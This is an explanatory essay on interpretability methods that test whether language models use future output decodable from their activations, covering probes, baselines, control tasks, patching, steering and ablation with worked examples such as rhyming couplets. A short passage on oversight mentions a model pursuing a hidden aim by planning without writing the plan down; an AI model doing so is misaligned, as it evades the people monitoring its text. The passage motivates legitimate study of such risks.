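# Testing whether a language model uses the future output that can be read from its activations

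## Decodable future output and the question of use

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. As it writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, from which researchers can often predict what the model will write several words or even sentences later. They have done so for rhymes, answers to questions and events in stories. A successful prediction shows that the activations carry information about the coming text, but not whether the model uses that information when it writes that text. To find out, researchers change the activations and check whether the text changes to match.

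In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) give a model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and let it write the second, which might be "and hoped that dawn would end the night". In the larger models they examined, the rhyme can already be predicted from the activations at the end of the first line, on average about eight steps before the rhyming word appears. This result is consistent with two processes. The second line may depend on rhyme information stored at the end of the first, or the model may write most of the line without regard to its ending and go back to the word "fright" only when a rhyme is due. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) call the second process improvisation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

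### Tokens, layers, attention and probes

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, or a single character such as a comma or a line break. At each token's position, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which adds its result to the list. GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, has 28 layers and a list of 4,096 numbers at each position. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the latest position to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

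Some parts of a layer work on one position at a time. Others, called attention heads, move information between positions. A head at one position assigns weights to the positions before it and copies information from those with the highest weights, so information travels only from earlier text to later text. In the couplet, the line break can receive information from "fright", and every position in the second line can receive information from the line break or directly from "fright". The direct route from "fright" causes much of the difficulty in testing for use.

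A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some property from activations. Most probes are linear. In Ma and Rui's work, the probe computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the activation, *W* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities over possible rhyme words. The probe does not affect what the language model writes. Future output counts as decodable when a probe predicts it clearly better than a stated baseline.

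### How a readout can predict the output and do nothing

Suppose the model improvises. The causal structure would then look like this:

```
                 +--> activation at the line break --> probe predicts "night"
                 |
prompt: "fright" |
                 |
                 +--> later positions read "fright" --> model writes "night"
```

The prompt causes both the readout and the output, so the two agree, but the activation at the line break does not affect the text. Erasing the rhyme information there would not change the text. Ma and Rui point to an ordinary way this can happen. If attention heads at the line break put a lot of weight on the rhyme word, the activation there will contain rhyme information whether or not any later computation uses it. The problem is quite general. When a model always selects its most probable token, the prompt fully determines the output,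 so a sufficiently powerful probe can predict that output from any activation that preserves enough of the prompt.

If the model does use the information, there is an arrow from the activation to the text:

```
prompt: "fright" --> activation at the line break --> model writes "night"
```

Both structures produce the same correlation between readout and output, so more recordings of the same kind will not distinguish them. Researchers can distinguish them by changing the activation while keeping the prompt fixed.

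Probes can detect information that a network does not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks they chose training data in which every sentence was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the judgement. They then probed for tense. With one common architecture the probe reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the word representations that the networks started with. In a companion experiment, starting with random ones instead cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. These were small networks of an older design, but according to the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the activations of current models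 can also hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never accesses.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses an auxiliary network to break activations down into sparse, interpretable features. It ranks these features by how much a probe relies on them and, separately, by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Many features that the probe weighted heavily had little effect on the answer, while a smaller set influenced both the probe and the answer. The features a probe weights heavily may well include some that the model uses, but the weights do not identify which ones.

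*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) raises a different objection. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe at the 6 could predict that 12 will appear three steps later, but the model needs no plan to get there because it only has to add two to the last number each time. Here, unlike in the improvised couplet, the model does use the activation that the probe reads. Changing the 6 to a 16 would change all the later numbers, by way of the next one. But the model is using the present number, from which the future one can be worked out.

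### Future Lens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt, on ordinary text, to predict tokens beyond the next one from GPT-J-6B's activation at one position and one layer. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the model's next token is "New", and the task is to recover "York" from the activation at "in". The best method got the token after next right in more than 48% of cases, against 20% for a baseline built from counts of adjacent tokens. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to recover at the last layer. Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. The conditions were favourable, because Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly and went no further than four tokens ahead.

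Pal and colleagues call their method a causal intervention. They moved the activation into a second run of GPT-J whose prompt consisted of ten trained vectors in place of words, supplied the intervening token ("New"), and recorded what the model predicted next. The moved activation does cause "York" to appear in the second run, but they had trained that prompt to bring the information out. The method therefore works here as an unusually powerful decoder, and its success is evidence that the information can be decoded. The result shows that GPT-J's own layers can turn the stored information into the right token, but not that they do so in the original sentence, where "Madison Square Garden" is still available to every later position.

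### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A language model is trained to predict the next token at each position, so it is not obvious why its activations should hold information about tokens further on. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. *Pre-caching* means computing something that doesn't help with the present token but will help with later ones. Training can produce it because corrections for an error at a later position pass back through attention and also adjust the computations at earlier positions. *Breadcrumbs* are features the model computes for the present token that also happen to predict later ones, and the 6 in the number sequence is a pure example.

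To measure how much pre-caching contributes, Wu and colleagues trained some models "myopically" by blocking the corrections that run from later errors to earlier activations. Later positions in a myopic model can still use information from earlier ones, but training has not adjusted the earlier ones to help them. The difference in error between a myopic and an ordinary model, called the myopia gap, measures the benefit of pre-caching.

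They began with an artificial task that nearly forces a network to compute ahead. Each position *n* receives a random number *x*ₙ, and the correct output is

*y*ₙ = *z*ₙ · [sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − *z*ₙ) · *x*ₙ

where *z*ₙ is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. So the network usually repeats the present number, but now and then it must add up the sines of the ten before it. A two-layer transformer has trouble computing ten sines at once. It does well if every position computes the sine of its own number in advance, although no position needs that sine for its own output. Ordinary training found this solution, and probes recovered the sine after the first layer. With *p* at 0.3 the error was 0.003, against 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

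Ordinary training still produced the precomputed sines when *p* was 0.01. At that setting, the chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. So in this network, even information that training put in place for later use usually goes unused, though a probe would find it every time.

The results were different on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, in both ways. Cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error per token, was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that could not read earlier positions at all. The myopic model thus kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier text without any pre-caching, which favours breadcrumbs. In further experiments with Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more as size increased. All of these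 models are small by current standards, so the GPT-2 figure is a poor guide to large models.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third source, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps at some positions also appears at others where it has no use. They also found a much larger myopia gap than Wu and colleagues did, 3.29 against 2.53, in tiny models trained on children's stories, so pre-caching can evidently matter a good deal for natural text.

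But decoders of future tokens may not be picking up pre-cached features. Rofin and colleagues removed features one at a time from Gemma 2, a model from Google, and compared the effect on the next token with the summed effect on all later tokens. They counted a feature as pre-cached if its effect on later tokens was large relative to its effect on the next one. They also trained a linear map, much like those in *Future Lens*, to predict tokens up to five steps further on. The map relied less on pre-cached features than on features with an immediate use, which Rofin and colleagues take as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The test used general text and short distances, though, and the balance could be different in a couplet, which needs a particular kind of word at a particular place.

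Pre-caching and breadcrumbs are both accounts of how the information got into the activations, and neither establishes whether the model uses it on a given input. A model can rely heavily on breadcrumbs, as the myopic GPT-2 shows, and it can also leave pre-cached sine values unused. Determining whether the model uses the information requires testing the trained model on the inputs in question.

### What a tester may claim

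"The model plans its rhyme" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence. For the couplet, from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The rhyme is decodable | A readout at the line break predicts the rhyme better than a stated baseline | Whether any later computation depends on it |
| The output follows a change | Altering activations towards another rhyme makes line two end in that rhyme | Which position supplies the rhyme |
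| The model reads the rhyme from the line break | The rhyme changes when only the line break is altered and "fright" stays intact | Whether the words before the rhyme depend on it |
| The words in between adapt | The altered line leads up to its new ending | Whether other prompts behave the same way |

Whether future output counts as decodable always depends on what the probe's performance is compared with. Ma and Rui use the term "planning-compatible representation" when a probe predicts the final word substantially better from one position than from others. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on story-writing models with two baselines. The probes could decode the type of an upcoming event at least four events ahead when the baseline used only the frequency of each type, but they had a significant advantage only for the next event when compared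 with predictors given the story so far.

The core of *forward planning* is that changing the representation changes the output accordingly. Hanna and Ameisen define it as a representation that causes the model to output a specific token or concept more than one step later. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) use the term more loosely, for creating earlier representations that encode properties of a later "goal" token. They add the causal requirement only when they define *successful* planning. The causal sense is more useful because without it, forward planning would mean little more than decodability.

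Forward planning in this sense still leaves open where the rhyme comes from. An experimenter who alters the activation at "fright" so that it resembles the activation at "pain" will probably get a line that rhymes with "pain". That effect is causal, but the intervention is close to editing the prompt, and it would also work on a model that purely improvises. Ma and Rui therefore use the term "causally active planning site" only for a position and layer where replacing the activation with one from a run that targets a different rhyme substantially redirects the output to that rhyme. The line break is the interesting candidate because replacing the activation there leaves the original rhyme word in place, available to any head that reads it directly. In most of the models they tested, a probe did well at the line break, but replacing the activation there had almost no effect.

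The most demanding claim is *backward planning*, in which the representation of a later word also affects the words that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen require both forward and backward planning for latent planning, and they illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would be forward planning. It would count as backward planning only if the representation of Austin also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" follows naturally whatever the capital is. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", however, the article has to be "an" because the noun will be "accountant". A model that writes "an" because it already represents "accountant" is planning backward.

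Maar and colleagues define backward planning as the use of planning representations to generate the tokens before the goal, and call it successful when those tokens make the goal more likely. This second condition is needed because a crude change to the activations can alter the words in between simply by disturbing the model, so altered words are weak evidence of planning unless they suit the new ending. Lindsey and colleagues reported changes that did suit the new ending in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The result surprised the researchers, who had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

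Two of the four claims are that the model reads the rhyme from the line break and that the words in between adapt to the rhyme. Each implies that the output depends on the information, but neither implies the other. The words in between could adapt to a rhyme that the model keeps reading from "fright" itself, without using the line break. A model could also read the rhyme from the line break and use it only for the final word. An experiment that establishes one of these claims therefore does not by itself test the other.

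### When use matters

Decodability is enough for some purposes. A probe can give early warning of what a model is about to write if it is reliable on inputs like those it was trained on, even if the model doesn't use the decoded information, just as a barometer can forecast rain without causing it. The calibration figures from *Future Lens* can be used to judge when to trust the decoded tokens.

Explaining a model's output takes more than decoding it from earlier activations. If we say that a model wrote "night" because it had stored the rhyme at the line break, we are claiming that it would have written something else had the stored rhyme been different. Controlling the output also requires that the model use the stored information, because changing information it doesn't use has no effect on the text. Jung and colleagues found that decodability did not guarantee control. Of the four models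 they tested, Gemma had the most decodable story events, but pushing its activations along the direction that a probe had found did not give the control over later events that the same method gave in OLMo, another open model.

It is harder to tell whether a probe will stay accurate on new inputs. If it predicts the output only because the prompt affects both the activations it reads and the output, it will stay accurate only while the prompt affects both in the same way. For example, a probe that has only learned to recognise the sound of "fright" will still predict "night" when the instructions change to ask for a second line that does *not* rhyme, even though the model no longer writes that word. If the model uses the information the probe reads, the prediction is more likely to change with the output, but a model that uses the information on one set of prompts may not use it on another.

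Whether the model uses the decoded output matters most when a probe is meant to reveal something the model does not write down. Hanna and Ameisen give oversight as a reason for studying latent planning, because a model that could plan without writing the plan down might pursue a hidden aim unnoticed by anyone monitoring its text. A probe that predicts such behaviour in test cases is helpful, but relying on it in untested situations requires some evidence that it detects what the behaviour depends on.

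## Building a readout that is worth testing

Researchers often test whether a model uses decoded information by changing the activation along the direction a probe has learned. If the output does not change as expected, the model may not use the information, or the probe's direction may have missed the part of the activation that the model does use. A poorly built probe makes it hard to tell these explanations apart.

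### Target, position, layer and data

In a test of use, the probe's target (what it learns to predict) should be the model's own later output rather than the correct answer, because the two differ whenever the model makes a mistake. The target should also not be too easy to guess from an obvious feature of the prompt. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked small models 784 factual questions and trained probes to predict, before the first word of the answer, whether a model would refuse or answer wrongly. One model, Qwen3-1.7B, refused 147 questions, all about events after its training data ended. Nearly all such questions name a year, so a probe could predict refusals by detecting recent dates. Kazei therefore also ran a comparison using only questions about that later period.

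The readout has to use activations from a position before the output it predicts, preferably well before. Kazei's probes use the last position of the prompt. The model computes the first token of its answer directly from the final-layer activation there, so a probe that predicts a refusal may only be detecting a word that typically opens one. The line break in a couplet is a better place to look for a plan because the rhyme is still several words away.

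Researchers usually train a probe at every layer and keep the best one, whose accuracy will be partly due to luck. Kazei took the best of 29 layers but the best of only four baselines, and warns that this difference alone could produce margins of a point or two. Choosing the layer on one set of examples and reporting accuracy on another removes the bias. But the layer where the probe is most accurate may still be the wrong place to intervene. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions predicted the count only weakly, yet replacing them could change the answer. In the final layers, they predicted the count well, but replacing them had no effect, apparently because attention no longer passed the information to the position that produces the answer. Intervening at several layers,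 including some where the probe does poorly, is therefore worthwhile.

What a good score means depends on how the data are split. If couplets ending in "fright" appear in both the training and the test data, a probe can succeed by recognising that word. A probe that learns the rhyme sound from "fright" and "light" and then succeeds on "kite" has learned something more general. Any preprocessing also has to be fitted on the training data only, as Kazei did when rescaling the activations and reducing them to 16 dimensions. The prompts for the later intervention should come from a third set that was not used to choose the probe.

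### What the readout has to beat

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common class. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Speaking up was right in about 13% of cases, so a predictor that always stays silent is about 87% accurate. When classes are this unbalanced, many researchers report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 whatever the class sizes.

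When the target is a word, the equivalent baseline uses only how often each word occurs. Ma and Rui applied it to ordinary text, where no rhyme constrains the later words. Their probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens ahead they were no longer clearly better than word frequencies in any of the three models tested. For a numerical target such as the number of tokens still to come, *How Much is Left?* (2026) uses the median as one baseline. It also compares the probe with a countdown, which estimates the total length from the prompt and subtracts one for each token written. A probe that can't beat the countdown may add nothing to what could already be predicted from the prompt.

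Researchers can also shuffle the labels and retrain the probe to see what score it reaches by chance, but beating that score is a weak test. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes three probe directions for capitulation, a model's tendency to give in and switch its answer. One scored 0.632, well above the shuffled-label score, but removing it from the activations did not change the model's behaviour. Removing another, which scored 0.710, also had no effect, while removing the third, which scored 0.778, reduced switched answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions are too few to set a threshold, but they show that a statistically significant probe can be useless for control.

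A *control task* measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, always the same one for that word, and trained new probes to predict these. Since the random labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

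- A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points.
- A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points.

The two probes perform equally well on the real task, but the more flexible one can learn almost anything from the same activations, which is a good reason to start with a linear probe. Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. In the network tested, probing the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than probing the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4 points).

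*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its control label never changes, so a probe can do no better than memorise the label for each word. Newer controls are better matched to the problem being studied. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a given point in a model's reasoning will succeed. Patches from earlier points succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting which point an activation came from. To exclude this, one control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same point. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

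The most informative comparison is usually with a predictor that sees only the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) builds a simple one by fitting the same kind of classifier as the probe, on the same data splits, to counts of words, word pairs or short character sequences, and keeping whichever does best. Jung and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for stories, using text embeddings. Probes that predict an answer before the model writes any reasoning need the same check.

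For telling Qwen's refusals from its wrong answers in Kazei's data, always guessing "wrong answer" would be 73% accurate. The probe beat the best text predictor on this task by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. For predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct, however, the probe's advantage over text was 2.4 points, which is within the variation between data splits.

A model computes its activations from the text, so in principle the text contains everything the activations do. If a readout beats a text predictor, that only shows that the information is easier to extract from the activations than it was for that predictor to extract from the words. If the readout fails to beat it, the model may still use the information. For example, a rhyming dictionary could predict a good deal about the couplet from "fright" alone, but the model might still store the rhyme at the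 line break and use it. The comparison is useful because it stops researchers from crediting the activations with a prediction that word counts can match.

### Three ways to fit a direction

The *difference of means* is the average activation for one class minus the average for the other, *μ*₁ − *μ*₀. It has no settings to tune, but it doesn't account for how widely the activations vary within each class.

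*Logistic regression* finds weights *w* and a constant *b* such that 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)) is a good estimate of the probability that activation *h* belongs to the first class. *Least squares* fits *w*·*h* + *b* directly to a numerical target by minimising the squared error. Both can also penalise large weights, which is called regularisation. Least squares with a penalty on the squared weights is called ridge regression.

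Changing the strength of a probe's penalty can greatly change its weights while barely changing its accuracy. *Decodability is Not Causality* trained logistic probes to classify whether a statement is true, using four penalty strengths, including none. Training accuracy was between 98% and 100% for all four. But the 30 sparse features with the largest weights under the strongest penalty had an overlap of only 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the top 30 under no penalty. When an activation has thousands of dimensions, many directions can separate the same examples, so accuracy alone does not determine which direction a probe finds.

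How much the methods disagree depends on the data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the directions found by logistic regression and by the difference of means, where 1 means the same direction. For compassion, the similarity was 0.98 or more in both models tested. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more. In Kazei's refusal data, the two directions were 63° apart, a cosine similarity of about 0.45.

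The best direction for reading a feature can differ from the best direction for changing it, because a good probe cancels irrelevant variation. Suppose that truth raises coordinate A of the activation, while sentence length raises A and B equally. The best probe computes A − B, which removes the effect of length. But pushing the activation along A − B also lowers B, which truth does not affect. If true and false sentences are equally long on average, the difference between their mean activations points along A alone. Reading along A is noisier because length still affects it, but pushing along A leaves B unchanged.

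Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this trade-off in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions ranging from one that corrects fully for variation within each class to the difference of means, and compared steering along them at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, steering along the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. Directions in between did better than either, but most of that advantage disappeared when the probe was trained on the same texts used for steering. An experimenter can reasonably use the more accurate probe to show that information is decodable, and include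 the difference of means when testing whether the model uses it.

Many researchers rescale each coordinate to have a standard deviation of 1 before they train a probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) points out that they must then divide each weight by its coordinate's original standard deviation before intervening along the probe's direction. Otherwise the intervention changes a different direction from the one the probe was scored on.

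### Why least squares can choose an unused direction

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how an accurate probe can point almost entirely along directions the model does not use. They describe the activations by their principal directions, which are perpendicular to each other and along which the activations are uncorrelated. Because of this, the fitting problem splits into a separate problem for each direction. If *z*ⱼ is the activation's coordinate on example *j* and *f*ⱼ is the target, both with their averages subtracted, ridge regression chooses the weight *w* that minimises

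Σ(*wz*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ)² + *λw*²

where *λ* is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by the number of examples *n* gives

*w* = cov / (variance + *λ*/*n*)

Here cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the target, and the variance is that of the coordinate. Without a penalty, even a tiny covariance gives a large weight to a direction with very little variance. In a finite sample, some covariance will appear by chance, typically about the standard deviation of the coordinate times that of the target, divided by √*n*.

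Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has variance 1. The model uses a direction that has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target. A second direction, which the model does not use, has variance 0.0001, or a standard deviation of 0.01. Its chance covariance with the target is about 0.01/√8,000, or 0.00011.

| Direction | Variance | Covariance | Weight without penalty | Weight with *λ*/*n* = 1 |
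|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Unused | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | about 1.1 | about 0.0001 |

Without the penalty, the probe points mostly along the unused direction. This hardly affects the predictions, because the unused coordinate varies so little. A change of one standard deviation in it moves the prediction by about 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the used coordinate. The effect on an intervention is much larger. If an experimenter replaces the activation's component along the probe's direction with that of another example, the used coordinate moves only about 5% of the way towards its value in the other example. With the penalty, it moves almost all the way. A real activation has thousands of directions, many of which may be unused, so the problem can be much worse than in this example.

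As the penalty *λ* grows, the weights become proportional to the activations' covariances with the target, so a direction unrelated to the target gets no weight even if its variance is high. With two classes, the weights in this limit are proportional to the difference between the class means.

### Testing the penalty by intervention

Emneby and colleagues tested this account in two networks. One was a small transformer trained on sequences from a process that moves at random between three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The target was the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. The correct prediction for this network is known exactly, so they could calculate what the output should be after any intervention.

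The other was Llama-2-7B, completing prompts such as "[name] was born in 19". They fitted probes for the year of birth at the last token of the name, in layer 8, several tokens before the model gives the decade. They then replaced the activation's component along the probe's direction with the same component from a person born in a different decade, and measured the squared error between the decade the model now predicted and the other person's decade of birth.

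In both networks, they compared the directions found by least squares and ridge regression with one found by distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction on the results of interventions.

| Network | Direction | Probe error | Intervention error | Angle from DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
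| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both cases, least squares gave the most accurate probe but the worst intervention. In Llama, its intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. An experimenter who tried only that probe might have concluded that the model does not use the information at the name, but ridge regression on the same activations cut the error roughly in half.

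Testing the probe on new examples does not always reveal the problem. It did in Llama, where the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's error barely changed. But in the small transformer, least squares still predicted new examples about ten times better than ridge regression, even though intervening along its direction had almost no effect. Sampling noise cannot explain this result, because the main experiment on that network used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Emneby and colleagues do not settle where the small covariances came from, but the least-squares formula magnifies them regardless.

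They chose the ridge penalty by its intervention error, which gave ridge regression an advantage over least squares, but they were choosing among only about a dozen probes, each fitted purely to predict the target. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to 90° apart, so an angle of 26° from the DAS direction is substantial agreement. The evidence is limited to one language model and to numerical targets, and even the best directions left about half of Llama's intervention error. The derivation shows why unpenalised least squares is risky, but not that ridge regression will find what the model uses. Anyone who follows their advice to choose the penalty by intervention should test the result on fresh prompts, because testing it on the prompts used to choose the penalty will inflate the measured effect.

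### A truth probe broken into features

A probe's largest weights can mislead even when its direction as a whole affects the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each prompt gave the model a factual statement and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe used layer 20 activations at the end of the prompt and separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Its direction was computed much like a difference of means, with an adjustment for whether a statement was negated.

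The sparse features came from a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation as a sum of features, each with its own direction and a strength that varies with the input. The probe's score is therefore roughly the sum of each feature's strength times its alignment with the probe. The probe's ranking ordered the 16,384 features by alignment alone, while the model's ranking used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each feature's strength would shift the answer. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though this is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

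Removing 16 of the features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing the same number of features that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6%, and removing as many random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips didn't reflect a general breakdown. The gap was smaller when the features were ranked on one half of the data and tested on the other. In that test, removing shared features flipped 12% of the answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

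However, the gradient ranking's top 16 features flipped only 5% of answers, about as few as the probe's, so the ranking is not a list of the features the model uses. A set chosen by both alignment and strength flipped 17.6%, nearly as many as the 18.1% flipped by removing the probe's whole direction. The probe therefore contained information about what drives the answer, but alignment alone was a poor way to locate it.

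In a breakdown of 90 answers that flipped when shared features were removed, 86 changed from "True" to "False". We would expect this from removing evidence of truth, but a general push towards "False" would look much the same. The answer was also the next token, so the experiment provides little evidence about information the model stores for later.

### Readable before the answers follow

Information may also become readable early in training, before the model's answers depend on it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through eight checkpoints between step 1,000 and step 143,000 of training. On four families of simple tasks, logistic probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the first checkpoint. The models' own answers took much longer to improve. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answers was 0.52 at step 1,000,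 barely better than guessing, and reached 0.91 only at the end.

The answers at step 1,000 could therefore hardly have depended on the information that the probe extracted almost perfectly. But Xun does not compare the probes with a text-only predictor or an untrained model, so the probes may have detected only differences in the wording of the prompts.

Xun also steered the models along the probe directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was no larger than random directions could plausibly produce. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions, and four of the five observed went the wrong way. But the test could easily have missed a small real effect in the two largest models, because a random push there typically had a larger effect than 0.016, the largest effect of any probe direction in any model. The results were indeterminate for both of Xun's preregistered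 hypotheses, which concerned how control develops with model size and training.

The steering test also used only the logistic probe's direction, and Sadeghi and Becker found that an accurate probe can give a poor direction for steering. The models may not have used the information, or they may have used it along a direction that Xun did not try. Repeating the test at the same checkpoints with the difference-of-means direction would help distinguish these two possibilities.

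## Carrying out the intervention: patching, steering and ablation

An intervention changes an activation partway through a run, and the model then computes the rest as usual. Patching replaces the activation with one from another run, steering adds a chosen vector to it, and ablation removes part or all of it.

### Patching from a donor run

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the basic procedure. For the couplet it goes like this:

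1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the content of interest. Ma and Rui pair the line ending in "a sudden sense of fright" with the same line ending in "fear".
2. Run the model on the donor prompt ("fear") and save the activation at one layer and position.
3. Run it on the original prompt ("fright"), overwrite the activation at the same layer and position, and let the model write the second line.
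4. Record whether the line now rhymes with "fear". In one successful run it read "and hoped that someone would appear".
5. Repeat for other layers and positions.

If *h* is the activation in the original run and *h′* the one in the donor run, step 3 is simply

*h* ← *h′*

The choice of donor determines what the test can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre shows where the model handles the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation shows where it stores the language. In the couplet prompts, "fright" and "fear" mean nearly the same thing, so a switch from one rhyme to the other is unlikely to come from a change of topic. Patching between these two prompts can't show how the model represents what they share, such as the couplet form.

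Patching replaces the whole activation, including parts that a probe does not read. To test one particular readout, an experimenter can swap only the component along the probe's direction *d*, scaled to length 1:

*h* ← *h* + (*d*·*h′* − *d*·*h*)*d*

Emneby and colleagues made this kind of swap in their experiment on years of birth.

### Steering along a direction, or removing it

Steering usually means adding a multiple of the difference of means between a target class and a source class, at one layer and position, while the model runs on a new prompt from the source class:

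*h* ← *h* + *α*(*μ*_target − *μ*_source)

Maar and colleagues computed each average from 85 first lines with the same rhyme and added the vector at a single position. An *α* of 1 moves the activation by the average distance between the classes. They found 1.5 or 2 worked more consistently, and suggest the extra length makes up for errors in estimating the vector. Other kinds of direction have no such natural scale. In the same model, Gemma 2 9B, they used a multiplier of 400 for a vector made from probe weights and 100 for one made from sparse features, so multipliers from different methods can't be compared directly.

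Averaging cancels whatever varies within a class, such as the topic of each line. This helps isolate the rhyme, but it also discards anything specific to one prompt. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares the two approaches on 42 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect that a Qwen model had answered incorrectly. Replacing the whole activation with one from a chosen donor corrected 57.1% of the answers, while adding an average difference corrected 19.0%. Replacing it with an activation from a randomly chosen question corrected 31.0%, so only the remaining 26.1 percentage points can be attributed to the donor's content.

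To remove a direction, an experimenter subtracts the activation's component along it. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, uses the formula

*h* ← *h* − ((*h* − *μ*)·*d*)*d*

where *μ* is the average activation. This sets the activation's coordinate along *d* to its average value and leaves everything perpendicular to *d* unchanged. Without *μ*, the coordinate would become zero, which may be a value the model never normally produces. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer replacing a whole activation with its average to replacing it with zeros for much the same reason. They prefer patching to both, because a donor activation is at least one that the model computed from real text.

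### Suppressing one feature and injecting another

Experimenters can also intervene on sparse features. Hanna and Ameisen use transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate the part of each layer that works on one position at a time (the MLP). A transcoder turns the MLP's input into a long list of feature strengths *z*, most of them zero, and multiplies the list by a matrix *W* to approximate the MLP's output. The experimenter edits the list to get *z′* and adds only the resulting change to the real output:

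MLP output ← MLP output + *W*(*z′* − *z*)

Adding only the change means that the transcoder's approximation errors do not enter the run.
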